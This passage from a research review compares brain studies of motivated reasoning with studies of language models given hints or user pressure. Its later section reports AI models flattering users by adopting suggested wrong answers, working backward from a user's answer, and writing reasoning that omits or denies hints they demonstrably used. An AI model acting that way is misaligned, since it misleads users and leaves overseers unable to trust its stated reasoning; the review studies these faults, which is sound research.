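In the scans, people whose starting points shifted more towards the desired answer showed a larger difference in activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, between trials where they gave that answer and trials where they did not. The size of a person's drift-rate bias did not predict this difference.

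This gives the striatum a different role from the one Westen proposed, in which partisans felt rewarded after reaching a biased conclusion. In the picture task, after allowing for the delay in the blood signal, activity in the nucleus accumbens was already higher about two seconds before the image appeared, so people could not yet have been enjoying a conclusion about it. The researchers suggest that the activity made people readier to give the answer they wanted.

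To examine perception, the team trained a classifier on activity in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that responds differently to faces and scenes. The training data came from a separate task in which people looked at clear pictures and judged whether a face was male or female, or whether a scene was indoors or outdoors. The classifier then estimated, for each blended image, the probability that the person was looking at a scene.

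The estimates made from brain activity rose with the actual proportion of scene in the image, and also when people hoped for a scene. The effect of hoping was small across the whole group (p = 0.04), and the team found it only in the half of participants whose answers were more biased. People with more bias in their brain activity also had more bias in their answers (a correlation of 0.69).

The bias in visual activity was more strongly associated with the drift rate than with the starting point. When the team used both to predict it, the coefficient was 0.49 for the drift rate (95% interval 0.17 to 0.82) and 0.26 for the starting point (−0.07 to 0.58), and only the first was significant. However, the intervals overlap widely. The data are therefore reasonable evidence that visual activity is related to the drift rate, but poor evidence that it is unrelated to the starting point.

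*A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing* later proposed that the amygdala and the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of brainstem cells that releases noradrenaline, strengthen the sensory record of desirable things, while dopamine in the striatum favours actions that serve a person's goals. Kaplan and colleagues had read amygdala activity in liberals as a possible sign of threat. Since the amygdala now appears in explanations of both resistance to bad news and attraction to good news, its activity alone cannot show which is happening.

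### Seeing, imagining and attending

Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, reviewed the evidence that beliefs and desires change what people see. They counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported such effects and argued that none made a compelling case. They attributed the results to a handful of recurring pitfalls.

The visual-cortex data partly answer the worry that people merely report what they want to see. If people saw every image accurately and then pressed the wrong button, a wish for a face should not make their visual activity more face-like. The classifier was also trained on a task with different questions, so it could not simply have detected the activity that accompanies the answer "face". People also had to give up money to misreport what they saw.

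However, Firestone and Scholl point out that parts of the visual cortex are involved in mental imagery, recall and the processing of rewards, as well as vision. A person who hopes for a face may picture one while waiting. The bet stayed on the screen for four seconds before the image appeared, and the blood signal is slow, so activity from an imagined face could have mixed with activity from the real image. Scanning some trials with a bet but no image would show how much of the bias was present before the image appeared.

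The bias could also have appeared after the decision. People usually answered well before the image disappeared, and after deciding on "face" they may have kept looking for the face in it. That would make visual activity more face-like without influencing the answer. MEG, with its finer timing, could better show whether the bias or the decision came first.

Attention is another possible explanation, which the Stanford team considers likely. Regions that help direct attention were more active when people gave the answer they wanted. A person hoping to see a face might focus on the eyes and mouth in the blended image and overlook the building. Firestone and Scholl distinguish changes in visual processing from changes in its input, such as when people close their eyes because they want darkness, so they would probably not accept selective attention as proof that a wish can change perception.

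The distinction matters less for the question of whether the brain keeps an accurate record. Someone who attends only to the face will have a poor record of the scene, even if their visual system works normally. So if attention explains the result, the wish still distorted the encoding, and a better readout could not fully recover what was lost. If imagery explains it, the brain may still hold an accurate record of the image alongside the imagined face, and the person's mistake is to confuse the two.

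### How much room the evidence leaves

Almost all the images were hard to judge. In each set of 40, only two were entirely face or entirely scene, and the other 38 contained between 35% and 65% scene. This matters because, in the drift-diffusion model, a wish changes answers more when the image is ambiguous. In the earlier example, a wish that added 0.1 to the drift rate raised the chance of answering "scene" from 50% to 55% for an evenly balanced image. If the image were clear enough to have a drift rate of 2, the same wish would raise the chance only from 98.2% to 98.5%, and an equally strong wish for a face would lower it only to 97.8%.

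The contradictions that Westen's team showed to partisans were probably easier to recognize than most of these blends, since people readily spotted the opposing candidate's. But a supporter could still reconcile Kerry's two loosely worded letters about the Gulf War. A wish could influence how the brain encodes those letters, much as it might influence how the brain encodes an ambiguous picture. It would have far less room to do so if Kerry had written "I voted for the war" in one letter and "I voted against the war" in the other.

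## Evidence recorded in the brain but left unused, 2020 to 2025

People also discount evidence against a choice they have just made, even when they have no reason to want either answer to be right. Psychologists treat this as a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. It is easier to study than partisanship because the evidence can be very simple, so researchers know exactly how much each person received.

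Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, used MEG to record brain activity in 25 people as they judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. After seeing the dots for about a third of a second, each person chose a direction and rated their confidence as high or low. They then saw a second burst of dots and chose again. The second burst always drifted the same way as the first, so it supported correct first choices and contradicted mistaken ones.

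The researchers trained a classifier to predict people's choices from their brain activity during the first burst, then applied it to the second. This gave a running score that should move towards "right" as a person takes in rightward dots. After a confident choice, the score moved quickly in the true direction if the second burst supported the choice, but hardly moved if the burst contradicted it. This difference was smaller after less confident choices.

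The effect was largest when people were confident, so inattention is unlikely to explain all of it. People who aren't watching are likely to misjudge the first burst and take in little of the second, which could produce part of this pattern, but they should seldom feel confident. In a separate experiment with 28 people, Rollwage and colleagues raised confidence without changing accuracy by adding dots that moved in both directions. People whose confidence rose more also tended to show a larger drop in how often they changed their minds (a correlation of −0.69).

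The running score cannot show where the contrary evidence was lost. The classifier was trained to predict choices, so it tracked the decision as it formed and did not measure how well the brain had recorded the dots. Suppose the second burst supplies 10 units of evidence against a choice. The decision moves by 2 if the brain records only 2 units and uses both, or if it records all 10 but gives them a fifth of their proper weight. Park and colleagues raise the same objection.

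### A partner who disagrees

In *Confirmation bias in the utilization of others' opinion strength*, Kappes, Harvey and colleagues (2020) used other people's opinions as the evidence. Participants arrived in pairs. Each judged whether 175 houses were listed at more or less than a stated price, and bet between 1 and 60 cents on each answer. Later, in an fMRI scanner, they saw each house again with what they believed were their partner's answer and bet, and could change their own bet but not their answer. A computer program had invented the partner's responses, making them agree with the participant's half the time.

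The 31 people in the analysis raised their bets by an average of 7.9 cents when the partner agreed and lowered them by 3.6 cents when the partner disagreed. Their final bets correlated with the size of an agreeing partner's bet (0.27) but not detectably with the size of a disagreeing partner's bet (0.05). Participants were right only 52% of the time, so they had little reason to be sure of their answers. Such certainty would have given them some reason to think that a disagreeing partner was guessing and to ignore the size of that partner's bet.

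The researchers focused on the posterior medial prefrontal cortex, towards the back of the frontal lobe's inner surface, because earlier studies had linked it to signs that a decision was wrong. When the partner agreed, activity there fell as the partner's bet rose. When the partner disagreed, activity should have risen with the bet, but the researchers found no reliable increase.

The brain seems to have kept some record of the bets that people ignored, although this result looks like a fault of encoding. Kappes and colleagues write in their abstract that "existing judgments alter the neural representation of information strength", but people remembered the partner's bet about equally well whether the partner had agreed or disagreed. Activity in a second region, the front part of the anterior cingulate, also followed the bet about equally closely in both cases.

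If the medial prefrontal signal is a record of the partner's bet, the brain recorded the bet poorly when the partner disagreed. If the signal is instead an estimate of one's own chance of being wrong, the brain has to use the bet to produce it, so the failure was in using the bet rather than recording it. The memory test favours the second explanation, but it covered only 20 trials, and a memory good enough to pass it may still have been vague when the person placed the final bet.

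### Twelve discs and an estimate

Park and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two explanations. They analysed data from 30 people, who each completed 1,856 trials over four MEG sessions. On every trial, twelve small checkered discs flashed one after another on an arc around the centre of the screen, at positions scattered randomly around a hidden average. The person then used a joystick to estimate that average.

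A vertical line marked the middle of the arc. The hidden average was never more than about 15 degrees from this line, while the discs had a standard deviation of 20 degrees around the average. So even when the average was on the right, many discs appeared on the left.

The sequence paused after the sixth disc. In two of the sessions, the person then said whether the hidden average was to the left or the right of the line. In the other two, instead of choosing, the person saw a cue that pointed to the correct side 75% of the time. Six more discs followed. Each counted as consistent if it appeared on the side the person had chosen or the cue had pointed to, and inconsistent if it appeared on the other side.

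This design can make consistent discs seem more influential even if people weigh all the discs equally. When the hidden average is far to the right, most discs appear on the right, people choose "right", and their final estimate is on the right too. Park and colleagues therefore compared consistent and inconsistent discs only on trials where the average was within 4 degrees of the line. When they tested this method on a simulated observer without any bias, it produced no false effect in that range.

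### Measuring what the brain records and what it uses

The researchers measured information in bits. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Let S be the position of a disc, R the brain's response to it and E the final estimate. The information that the response carries about the disc is

I(S;R) = Σ p(s,r) log₂ [p(s,r) / (p(s) p(r))]

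The sum covers every combination of position and response. Here p(s,r) is how often a combination occurs, and p(s) and p(r) are how often that position and that response occur overall. If the response is unrelated to the position, I(S;R) is zero. The same formula gives I(R;E), the information the response carries about the estimate, and I(S;E), which shows how closely the estimate depends on the disc.

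I(S;R) is a measure of encoding. To measure readout, Park and colleagues used intersection information, which is the part of the information about the disc that also informs the estimate:

II(S;R;E) = min[SI(E;{S,R}), SI(S;{E,R})]

SI stands for shared information. The first term is the information about the estimate that one could get from either the disc or the brain response. The second is the information about the disc that one could get from either the estimate or the brain response. The first term equals the largest value of I(S;R) − I(S;R|E) across all joint distributions that preserve the observed relationships of the estimate with the disc and with the response. Here I(S;R|E) is the information about the disc that remains in the response once the estimate is known. The second term is found in the same way, with S and E exchanged.

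Pica, Piasini and colleagues introduced intersection information in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (2017). They take the smaller of the two terms because the first can be above zero even when the response carries no information about the stimulus. They also prove that intersection information cannot exceed I(S;R), I(R;E) or I(S;E).

An example adapted from one by Panzeri and colleagues shows how a brain could hold information without using it. A disc appears on the left or the right, and two groups of neurons, A and B, respond. The four trials below are equally likely. The person answers "right" whenever A is more active than B.

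| Disc | Activity of A | Activity of B | A + B | A − B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | Right |
| Right | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 | Left |
| Left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Right |
| Left | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | Left |

The sum of A and B is 6 for every disc on the right and 2 for every disc on the left, so the activity reveals the side perfectly and I(S;R) is 1 bit. The activity also predicts the answer perfectly, so I(R;E) is 1 bit too. But the person answers correctly only half the time, so I(S;E) is zero, and so is intersection information, which cannot exceed it. If the person answered "right" whenever the sum was above 4, all four measures would be 1 bit.

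Pica and colleagues found large differences of this kind in neural recordings from mice that had learned to turn left or right according to where a sound came from. Neurons in the auditory cortex and the posterior parietal cortex carried similar amounts of information about the sound's location, but intersection information made up about 24% of it in the auditory cortex and 73% in the parietal cortex.

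### What changed after the choice

Park and colleagues found that people gave less weight to discs that contradicted their choice or the cue, but only for the seventh and eighth discs. Among the first six, discs that agreed with the later choice or cue had no more influence than discs that didn't.

It is sensible to let a cue that is usually right shift the final estimate, but that alone would not explain why people neglected the seventh and eighth discs in particular. The average depends equally on all twelve discs, whatever their order.

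The researchers focused their brain analysis on what they call the dorsal visual cortex, a group of areas in the parietal lobe that help people locate things in space. They had enough trials from 29 people to compare the two kinds of disc, and they pooled the data from the seventh and eighth discs.

| Inconsistent discs compared with consistent ones | After a cue | After a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the estimate, I(S;E) | Lower | Lower, with a larger gap |
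| Encoding, I(S;R) | No detectable difference (Bayes factor 0.210) | No detectable difference (Bayes factor 0.359) |
| Readout, II(S;R;E) | Lower | Lower |

The Bayes factor of 0.210 for the cue means that the data were 4.8 times as probable if encoding did not differ as if it did. For the choice, the factor of 0.359 means they were 2.8 times as probable. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, thechance that encoding did not differ rises to 83% for the cue and 74% for the choice.

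Readout fell more in the dorsal visual cortex than anywhere else in the cortex, and it also fell significantly in a neighbouring parietal region. People who neglected inconsistent discs more in their estimates tended to show larger falls in both regions. Differences in encoding were almost unrelated to this behaviour.

The researchers repeated the analysis with an ordinary decoder, which is easier to follow than intersection information. It predicted the discs' actual positions about equally well for consistent and inconsistent discs, but its predictions matched people's final estimates more closely for consistent discs.

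### Matched and mismatched directions

Park and colleagues describe brain activity geometrically to explain how evidence could be encoded well but used poorly. In the example above, each trial is a point on a graph, with A's activity on one axis and B's on the other. Moving the disc from left to right raises both, which shifts the point along a diagonal. The answer depends on the difference between A and B, which changes along the other diagonal. The two diagonals are at right angles, so moving the disc doesn't affect the answer.

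The mismatch can also be partial. Suppose the person relies on A alone, answering "right" when it is above 2 and "left" when it is below 2, and guessing when it is exactly 2. The angle between the two directions is then 45 degrees, and the person is right 75% of the time, compared with 100% when the directions match perfectly and 50% when they are at right angles. The neurons respond to the disc in the same way in all three cases.

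Park and colleagues propose that the two directions match well for consistent discs and less well for inconsistent ones. The noisy readout in their simulations should make brain activity predict the estimate less well in general, which would lower I(R;E). They saw no clear difference in I(R;E) between consistent and inconsistent discs, which fits a mismatch somewhat better than a noisy readout.

A mismatch could also explain the moving-dots result. The running score would stay nearly flat if the brain recorded the second burst accurately but in a direction that the forming decision did not follow. The second burst lasted 350 milliseconds, about as long as the seventh and eighth discs together.

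### How firm the result is

The evidence is too weak to support Park and colleagues' claim that their findings "refute" selective encoding. This is especially true after a choice, where they themselves describe the support for equal encoding as weak. They call the cue result strong, but its Bayes factor of 0.210 is moderate on other common scales.

An encoding fault could also be harder to detect than a readout fault. Suppose the brain response carries 10 units of information about a consistent disc, and 4 of them inform the estimate. If poorer encoding of inconsistent discs removed one of those 4, intersection information would fall by 25%, but I(S;R) would fall by only 10%. Such a hidden loss is less likely, however, because after a choice the response carried slightly, though not significantly, more information about inconsistent discs than about consistent ones.

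The measurements were coarse as well. MEG cannot pick out single neurons, and single-neuron studies have found that attention can change how the visual cortex represents what an animal sees. Park and colleagues also summarized each area's activity as up to 15 patterns, calculated the information in each pattern alone, and averaged the results. This method can miss information available only from several patterns together.

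In the earlier example, each of the two groups of neurons carries half a bit about the disc, so the average is 0.5, but together they carry a full bit. Now suppose that for inconsistent discs the two groups always rise and fall together, with activity of (4, 4) or (2, 2) for a disc on the right and (2, 2) or (0, 0) for one on the left. Each group still carries half a bit, so the average is unchanged, but the pair now carries only half a bit too, and the brain has lost half its information about the disc. Park and colleagues think it unlikely that the average hides a difference of this kind, but they cannot rule it out.

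The lower intersection information is also weaker evidence than it seems. Pica and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not show whether a region passes information on to behaviour or only resembles another region that does. Suppose the parietal cortex held a perfect copy of every disc's position, but people based their estimates on activity elsewhere. Intersection information in the parietal cortex would equal I(S;E), and would fall whenever people gave a disc less weight.

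So the fall in readout partly repeats the behavioural result. The correlation across people has the same problem, because anyone who neglects inconsistent discs will tend to show lower intersection information for them. The decoder's predictions would also match the estimates less closely, even if the region played no part in producing them. The case for evidence that is recorded but unused therefore rests mainly on two simpler findings: inconsistent discs influenced the estimate less, and the brain appeared to encode them about as well as the others. Many visual areas carried information about the discs, and the effect was largest in the parietal cortex, but it is less certain that the readout goes wrong there.

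A stricter test would compare trials in which the disc appeared in exactly the same place. Suppose a disc is at 10 degrees, but the decoder puts it at 14 degrees on some trials and at 6 on others. If people's estimates are further to the right on the first set of trials, they probably draw on that activity or on something that shares its errors. A weaker link for inconsistent discs would point more clearly to a fault in readout. Panzeri and colleagues also recommend altering the activity directly to see whether behaviour changes, which is much easier in animals than in people.

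Park and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from a deliberate decision, and that incentives could therefore reduce it. The timing makes this doubtful. The seventh and eighth discs took up only the first 300 milliseconds after the pause, and someone who had decided to ignore contrary evidence would presumably have kept ignoring it after that.

### From discs to politics

Participants had no reason to want the discs to be on the left or the right. People may like to be proved right about a choice, but the bias also appeared after a cue, when they had made no choice to defend. It was stronger after a choice, which might reflect a wish to be consistent, but everyone completed the cue sessions first, so practice or fatigue could also have contributed. The experiment shows that confirmation bias does not require a motive, but it does not show what a motive would add.

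The discs were also easy to see and locate, and the uncertainty came from how widely they were scattered. A wish did seem to change visual activity in the experiment with blended faces and scenes, but there people had money at stake and the images themselves were ambiguous. The two results are therefore compatible. The brain may record clear evidence accurately and then neglect it, while a wish can distort the record of ambiguous evidence.

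Recent brain studies of political material do not show how accurately a person encoded an unwelcome fact and how much of that record informed their judgment. Zebarjadi and colleagues compared how closely brain activity matched between people listening to the same narratives about immigration. *The paradoxical brain* (2024) reports a similar measure of alignment before and after an attempt to moderate people's political views. In *Default egocentrism* (2023), Welborn, Dieffenbach and Lieberman decoded people's support for policies from activity in the default mode network, and found that a partly shared pattern represented other people's support for them. These decoded attitudes are closer to conclusions than to records of evidence.

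One obstacle is the number of trials needed. Park and colleagues required at least 81 for each measure in each condition, and usually had about 200. Kaplan's liberals read about 40 challenges to their political beliefs, each only once. A language model could easily be given hundreds of arguments, but a person would tire of them and start to recognize them. Arguments also have no obvious equivalent of a disc's position, which is the exact number an accurate record would contain.

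Opinion polls would avoid both problems. Researchers could keep the twelve discs and tell a party's supporters that each one shows the result of a poll, with positions further to the right meaning a larger lead for their candidate. The supporters would estimate the average lead, and do the same for two candidates in a foreign election they did not care about. If a wish distorts encoding, brain activity should carry less information about bad polls than about good ones, but only in their own candidate's election. If it affects readout, the brain should encode both kinds of poll equally well, but the bad ones should have less influence on the estimate. A bonus for accurate estimates would discourage people from reporting a larger lead than they believed.

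## Language models given a reason to prefer an answer, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 a group of computer scientists borrowed from brain imaging to look for concepts such as honesty inside language models. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, named their method linear artificial tomography and likened its three steps to a neuroimaging study:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in the thing of interest. One might call for an honest answer and the other for a dishonest one.
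2. Record the model's activations for both prompts.
3. Subtract one recording from the other in each pair, and find the direction in which the differences mainly lie.

The subtraction is a contrast, as in fMRI. To find the direction, the researchers mostly used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points spreads out most. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, and four pairs of prompts give the differences (4, 1), (4, −1), (4, 1) and (4, −1). Honesty has a large and steady effect on the first number, but the points vary only in the second, so the analysis would wrongly pick the second. Zou and colleagues therefore reversed the sign of every other difference. The points become (4, 1), (−4, 1), (4, 1) and (−4, 1), which vary only in the first number. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the method a foundational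 technique.

Zou and colleagues tested a truth direction on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. The usual scoring method counts the answer a model rates as the most probable text as its choice. By that measure, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters got 29.9% of the questions right, while the truth direction picked the right answer up to 69.8% of the time. The researchers concluded that the model often "knowingly" gave answers that departed from its internal concept of truth, which would be a fault in what it reports. But asking the model how truthful each answer was raised its score to 59.2%, so much of the gap came from the scoring method. A popular myth can be very probable text even if the model would call it false when asked. It is also debatable what a truth direction measures.

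As with decoding from a brain, this method alone shows only a correlation. Zou and colleagues therefore recommend also altering the activity or removing it, as in a lesion study.

### The same question with and without a hint

TruthfulQA gives a model no particular reason to prefer one answer. Researchers most often supply such a reason by adding a hint to a question and comparing the model's answers with and without it, a design that goes back to Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), biasing text in the original study shifted the models' answers significantly, but their written reasoning did not mention it.

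These paired prompts give a much better controlled comparison than Westen's study, where the neutral men differed from the partisans' candidates in many ways. If the model always picks its most probable next token, any difference between its two answers must come from the added text.

It is less clear that a hint gives a model a motive. A common hint is that an expert favours option A. An expert's opinion is normally evidence, so a model that moves towards A may be doing what Kahan's truth-seeking reasoner would do. The researcher knows the hint is uninformative, because the experiment attaches it to wrong options as readily as to right ones, but doesn't tell the model.

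Researchers have also used paired prompts to measure how often a model acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. This requires only the model's text, so they can test large models whose activations are hard to obtain. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mentioned such hints significantly more often than other models did. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the average rate for newer open models ranged from 39.8% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 74.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by type of hint. When hints changed its answer, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of one type but only 24.2% of those designed to elicit sycophancy, or agreement with a user at the expense of accuracy.

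These rates describe what a model writes about the hint, not whether the model still represented the right answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning text can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so silence about it is ambiguous. Denial is harder to reconcile with faithful reasoning, and *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in the question while demonstrably using them.

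### Motivated, resistant and aligned answers

Mirtaheri and Belkin combined paired prompts with probes. They tested three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B). They took 4,000 questions each from MMLU (academic and general knowledge), AQuA (algebra) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), and 1,000 from ARC-Challenge (science). They kept a fifth of all the questions for testing.

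They wrote a separate hinted prompt for every option of every question, using three types of hint:

- A sycophancy hint says that an expert indicates the answer is, for example, B.
- A consistency hint makes it look as though the model has already answered B, and asks it to explain its reasoning.
- A metadata hint marks B as the correct choice in a tag of the kind that programmers use to label data.

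The researchers then labelled each response by comparing the answers with and without the hint.

| Answer without the hint | Hinted option | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | Motivated |
| A | B | A | Resistant |
| A | A | A | Aligned |

Models sometimes switched to an option the hint had not favoured, such as from A to C when the hint favoured B, but this was uncommon. Any extra text might lead an uncertain model to change its answer, but if the switches were random, a model that moved away from A on a four-option question would choose C or D twice as often as B. Most of the motivated cases therefore probably reflect the hint's content.

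Consistency hints produced the most motivated answers and metadata hints the fewest. The models followed the hints least often on algebra and much more often on everyday knowledge, where a wrong option may be easier to defend. Gemma, the smallest model, had the highest share of motivated answers.

### What the probes detected

The main probe in this study is a recursive feature machine. It classifies a new activation vector by its similarity to labelled examples, and it learns which differences between vectors to ignore. The similarity of two vectors x and x′ is

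K = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)) / L)

where M sets how much each direction counts and L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The probe makes predictions, measures which directions affect them most, gives those directions more weight in M, and repeats the process ten times. Suppose two vectors differ by 1 in a number that helps to predict the label and by 2 in a number that doesn't, and that L is 1. If both numbers count equally, the similarity is e^−√5, or about 0.11. Once M gives the unhelpful number no weight, the similarity rises to e^−1, or about 0.37.

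Mirtaheri and Belkin first trained probes to identify which option the hint had favoured. For sycophancy and metadata hints, they left out responses whose reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". At the end of the reasoning, the probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma in every setting. They were less accurate for Llama, but still well above chance.

The researchers also tracked probe accuracy through the reasoning in one case, Qwen answering MMLU questions with a sycophancy hint. At layer 20, accuracy was 0.99 at the start, fell nearly to chance (0.25) in the middle, and rose to 0.95 at the end. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost the hint, because the hint remained in the prompt and each probe read only one token's vector at one layer. The rise at the end may partly reflect the answer the model was about to give, which was often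 the hinted one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probes also recovered the hint when the model's answer went against it.

The probes that predicted a motivated answer before the model began reasoning had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82 for separating motivated cases from all others, depending on the model, the questions and the type of hint. A probe at the lower end of that range is too unreliable for judging a single answer. A probe could also do fairly well by detecting the model's uncertainty instead of the hint's influence, since a model that is unsure of a question is presumably easier to sway. Running the same probes on the unhinted prompts would show how much of their success depended on the hint.

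The comparison with GPT-5 nano, which read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, used the narrower task of separating motivated cases from aligned ones, where the model gives the hinted answer with or without the hint. Probes applied after the reasoning beat GPT-5 nano by a large margin for Qwen and Gemma but a small one for Llama. However, the probes had trained on thousands of labelled examples from the model they were judging, while GPT-5 nano had only a description of the task. The comparison also left out responses that mentioned the hint, which a reader would find easiest to classify. The result suggests that the activations contain information that is hard to get from the text, but a stronger reader might narrow the gap.

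The labels do not depend on which option is correct, so these probes can at best detect the hint's influence. They do not show that a model ever represented the correct answer, or that it still does when it gives the hinted one.

### Working backward from a suggested answer

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked more directly at how a suggested answer shapes a model's reasoning. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes their method, circuit tracing. The researchers break a model's activity into features, patterns that correspond to concepts such as the number 5, and map how these features raise or lower one another's activity.

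In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it could not do directly. In the prompt, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, a value it had reached by working backward from the user's answer. The traced circuit showed that features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 had combined to produce 4/5.

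The researchers also tested this explanation by intervening. When they suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the reasoning consistently led to the new one. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model calculated correctly and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

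This is stronger evidence about the process than a probe can give, because the interventions changed the outcome. But it is a poor example of a model ignoring what it has recorded, because the researchers found no sign that the model had calculated the cosine, and it probably had no right answer recorded. The model was more like the people in Bullock's study who did not know a fact and guessed in their party's favour.

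Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, and that tracing even a short prompt takes a person several hours. The cosine problem was also one of a few examples chosen for study, so it shows that backward reasoning happens but not how often.

### When the suggested answer takes the lead

A better test uses questions the model can answer correctly on its own, because researchers can then check, layer by layer, whether the correct answer is ever the most probable before the model gives a wrong one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used the logit lens, which converts the vector at each layer into answer probabilities as though it were the final one. No option stood out in the early layers. After layer 16, the probability of the correct answer rose sharply when the prompt contained only the question, but when the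 prompt included the user's opinion, the user's wrong answer rose instead. The model encoded that opinion in earlier layers than those where one answer became clearly more probable.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found a similar split at around layers 16 to 19. With the user's opinion in the prompt, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". This counts against the idea that the model reaches the right answer and then switches to the user's. The model could still hold a record of the right answer that the logit lens misses, because the logit lens picks up only the directions that affect the next token. It would also miss the record of the disc's side in the earlier example of two groups of neurons.

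*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that twelve open models register a user's error with the same circuitry they use for any false statement, and then agree with the user anyway. The conclusion that the models hold an internal record of the error depends on whether that circuitry represents falsehood.

The results differ when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on science questions. Each question came at the end of a conversation in which the user talked about a personal stake or uncertainty and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in more than half of ten attempts without this pressure, so a wrong answer was unlikely to result from ignorance alone.

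Duszenko looked for the sentence that committed a model to the wrong answer by restarting the reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. If 16 of the 20 continuations from before a sentence reached the right answer but only 4 of the 20 from after it did, the sentence lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points. Duszenko called a sentence a sycophantic anchor if it lowered accuracy by at least 50 points.

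In one conversation, a user whose grandmother came from a village destroyed by a tsunami asked a model what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The user suggested tidal waves and sedimentation, but the right answer was earthquakes and volcanoes. At first, the model favoured the right answer over the suggested one, with a log probability ratio of +5.4, or about 220 to 1 if the logarithm is natural. In the fifth sentence of its reasoning, the model mentioned the village and leaned towards the user's suggestion. The log ratio fell to −2.4, or about 11 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer.

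In this example, the model favored the right answer by a wide margin until it wrote a sentence against it. That sentence then became part of the text the model had to continue, so the later preference for tidal waves may partly reflect a tendency to stay consistent with earlier text.

Duszenko also used probes to try to detect the coming agreement at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) was 55% to 68%, rising to between 73% and 78% at the anchor. Duszenko concludes that this rules out the prompt settling the outcome in advance, which goes too far, since 68% is clearly better than chance and the non-linear probes in Mirtaheri and Belkin's study found some advance signal at the same stage. The two studies used different labels and measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but both are consistent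 with a lean that begins with the prompt and grows as the model writes.

### Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer

Sometimes a model's written reasoning reaches the right answer but its reply gives a different one. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, studied this by asking a question and then challenging the model eight times without new evidence. The challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to a claim that most people disagreed, and two named a wrong answer. In one exchange, Qwen3-32B correctly answered a question about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found (option C). After a single "Are you sure?", its reasoning again reached C, but its reply gave D.

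A second model read each piece of reasoning, without seeing the question, and identified the answer it reached. Li and colleagues looked at the cases where Qwen3-32B first abandoned a correct answer. With reasoning switched on, the reasoning still reached the correct answer in about half of these cases. With it switched off, the figure fell to 13% on one set of questions and 15% on another. The researchers conclude that a separate reasoning stage creates this gap between reasoning and answer.

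Their percentages and sample sizes imply the following counts, which suggest a different emphasis.

| First wrong answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency, text still reached the right answer | 34 | 23 |
| MT-Consistency, text did not | 33 | 156 |
| MMLU-Pro, text still reached the right answer | 20 | 12 |
| MMLU-Pro, text did not | 20 | 70 |

The percentage rose mostly because switching reasoning on removed most of the cases in which both the text and the answer were wrong. It added only a few cases in which the text was right and the answer wrong. With reasoning off, the second model presumably had only the ordinary reply to read, and such a reply would seldom argue for one option and then choose another.

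In 80 cases, Qwen3-32B had reasoned its way to the right answer and then given a wrong one. For these cases, Li and colleagues also measured the probability of each option at the point after the reasoning where the answer letter comes next. The correct option was still the most probable in 84% of them. This looks like direct evidence that the model had the right answer and failed to report it.

The 84% figure is less impressive when compared with 197 other cases, in which the reasoning reached a wrong answer but the model then gave the right one. The correct option led in only 1.5% of those cases. In both groups, the leading option usually matched the written reasoning rather than the final answer. A model that has just written "the answer is C" will rate C as the likely next letter, so the 84% mostly reflects that the written reasoning was right.

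It also leaves the wrong answers unexplained. If C was the most probable letter when the model chose, the model could give D only through a random draw. Otherwise, the measurement did not reproduce the conditions under which the model answered. The researchers suspect that attention to the user's letter overrides the reasoning at a late stage. As evidence, they report that the mismatches were concentrated in the rounds where the user named a wrong option, which chance alone would not explain.

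### Pressure that carries no evidence

None of these studies fully separates pressure from evidence, because a user who disagrees might know something the model doesn't. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) solved this problem by stating how reliable the user was. The models had to work out which of two hidden states was true from signals of known strength, so the researchers could calculate the right conclusion exactly.

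If the signals favour A by 6 to 1 and the user says B, whether the model should switch depends on how often the user is right. If the user is right 90% of the time, the odds become 6 × 1/9, or 0.67 to 1, and the model should switch to B. If the user is right half the time, the odds stay at 6 to 1 and the model should ignore the remark.

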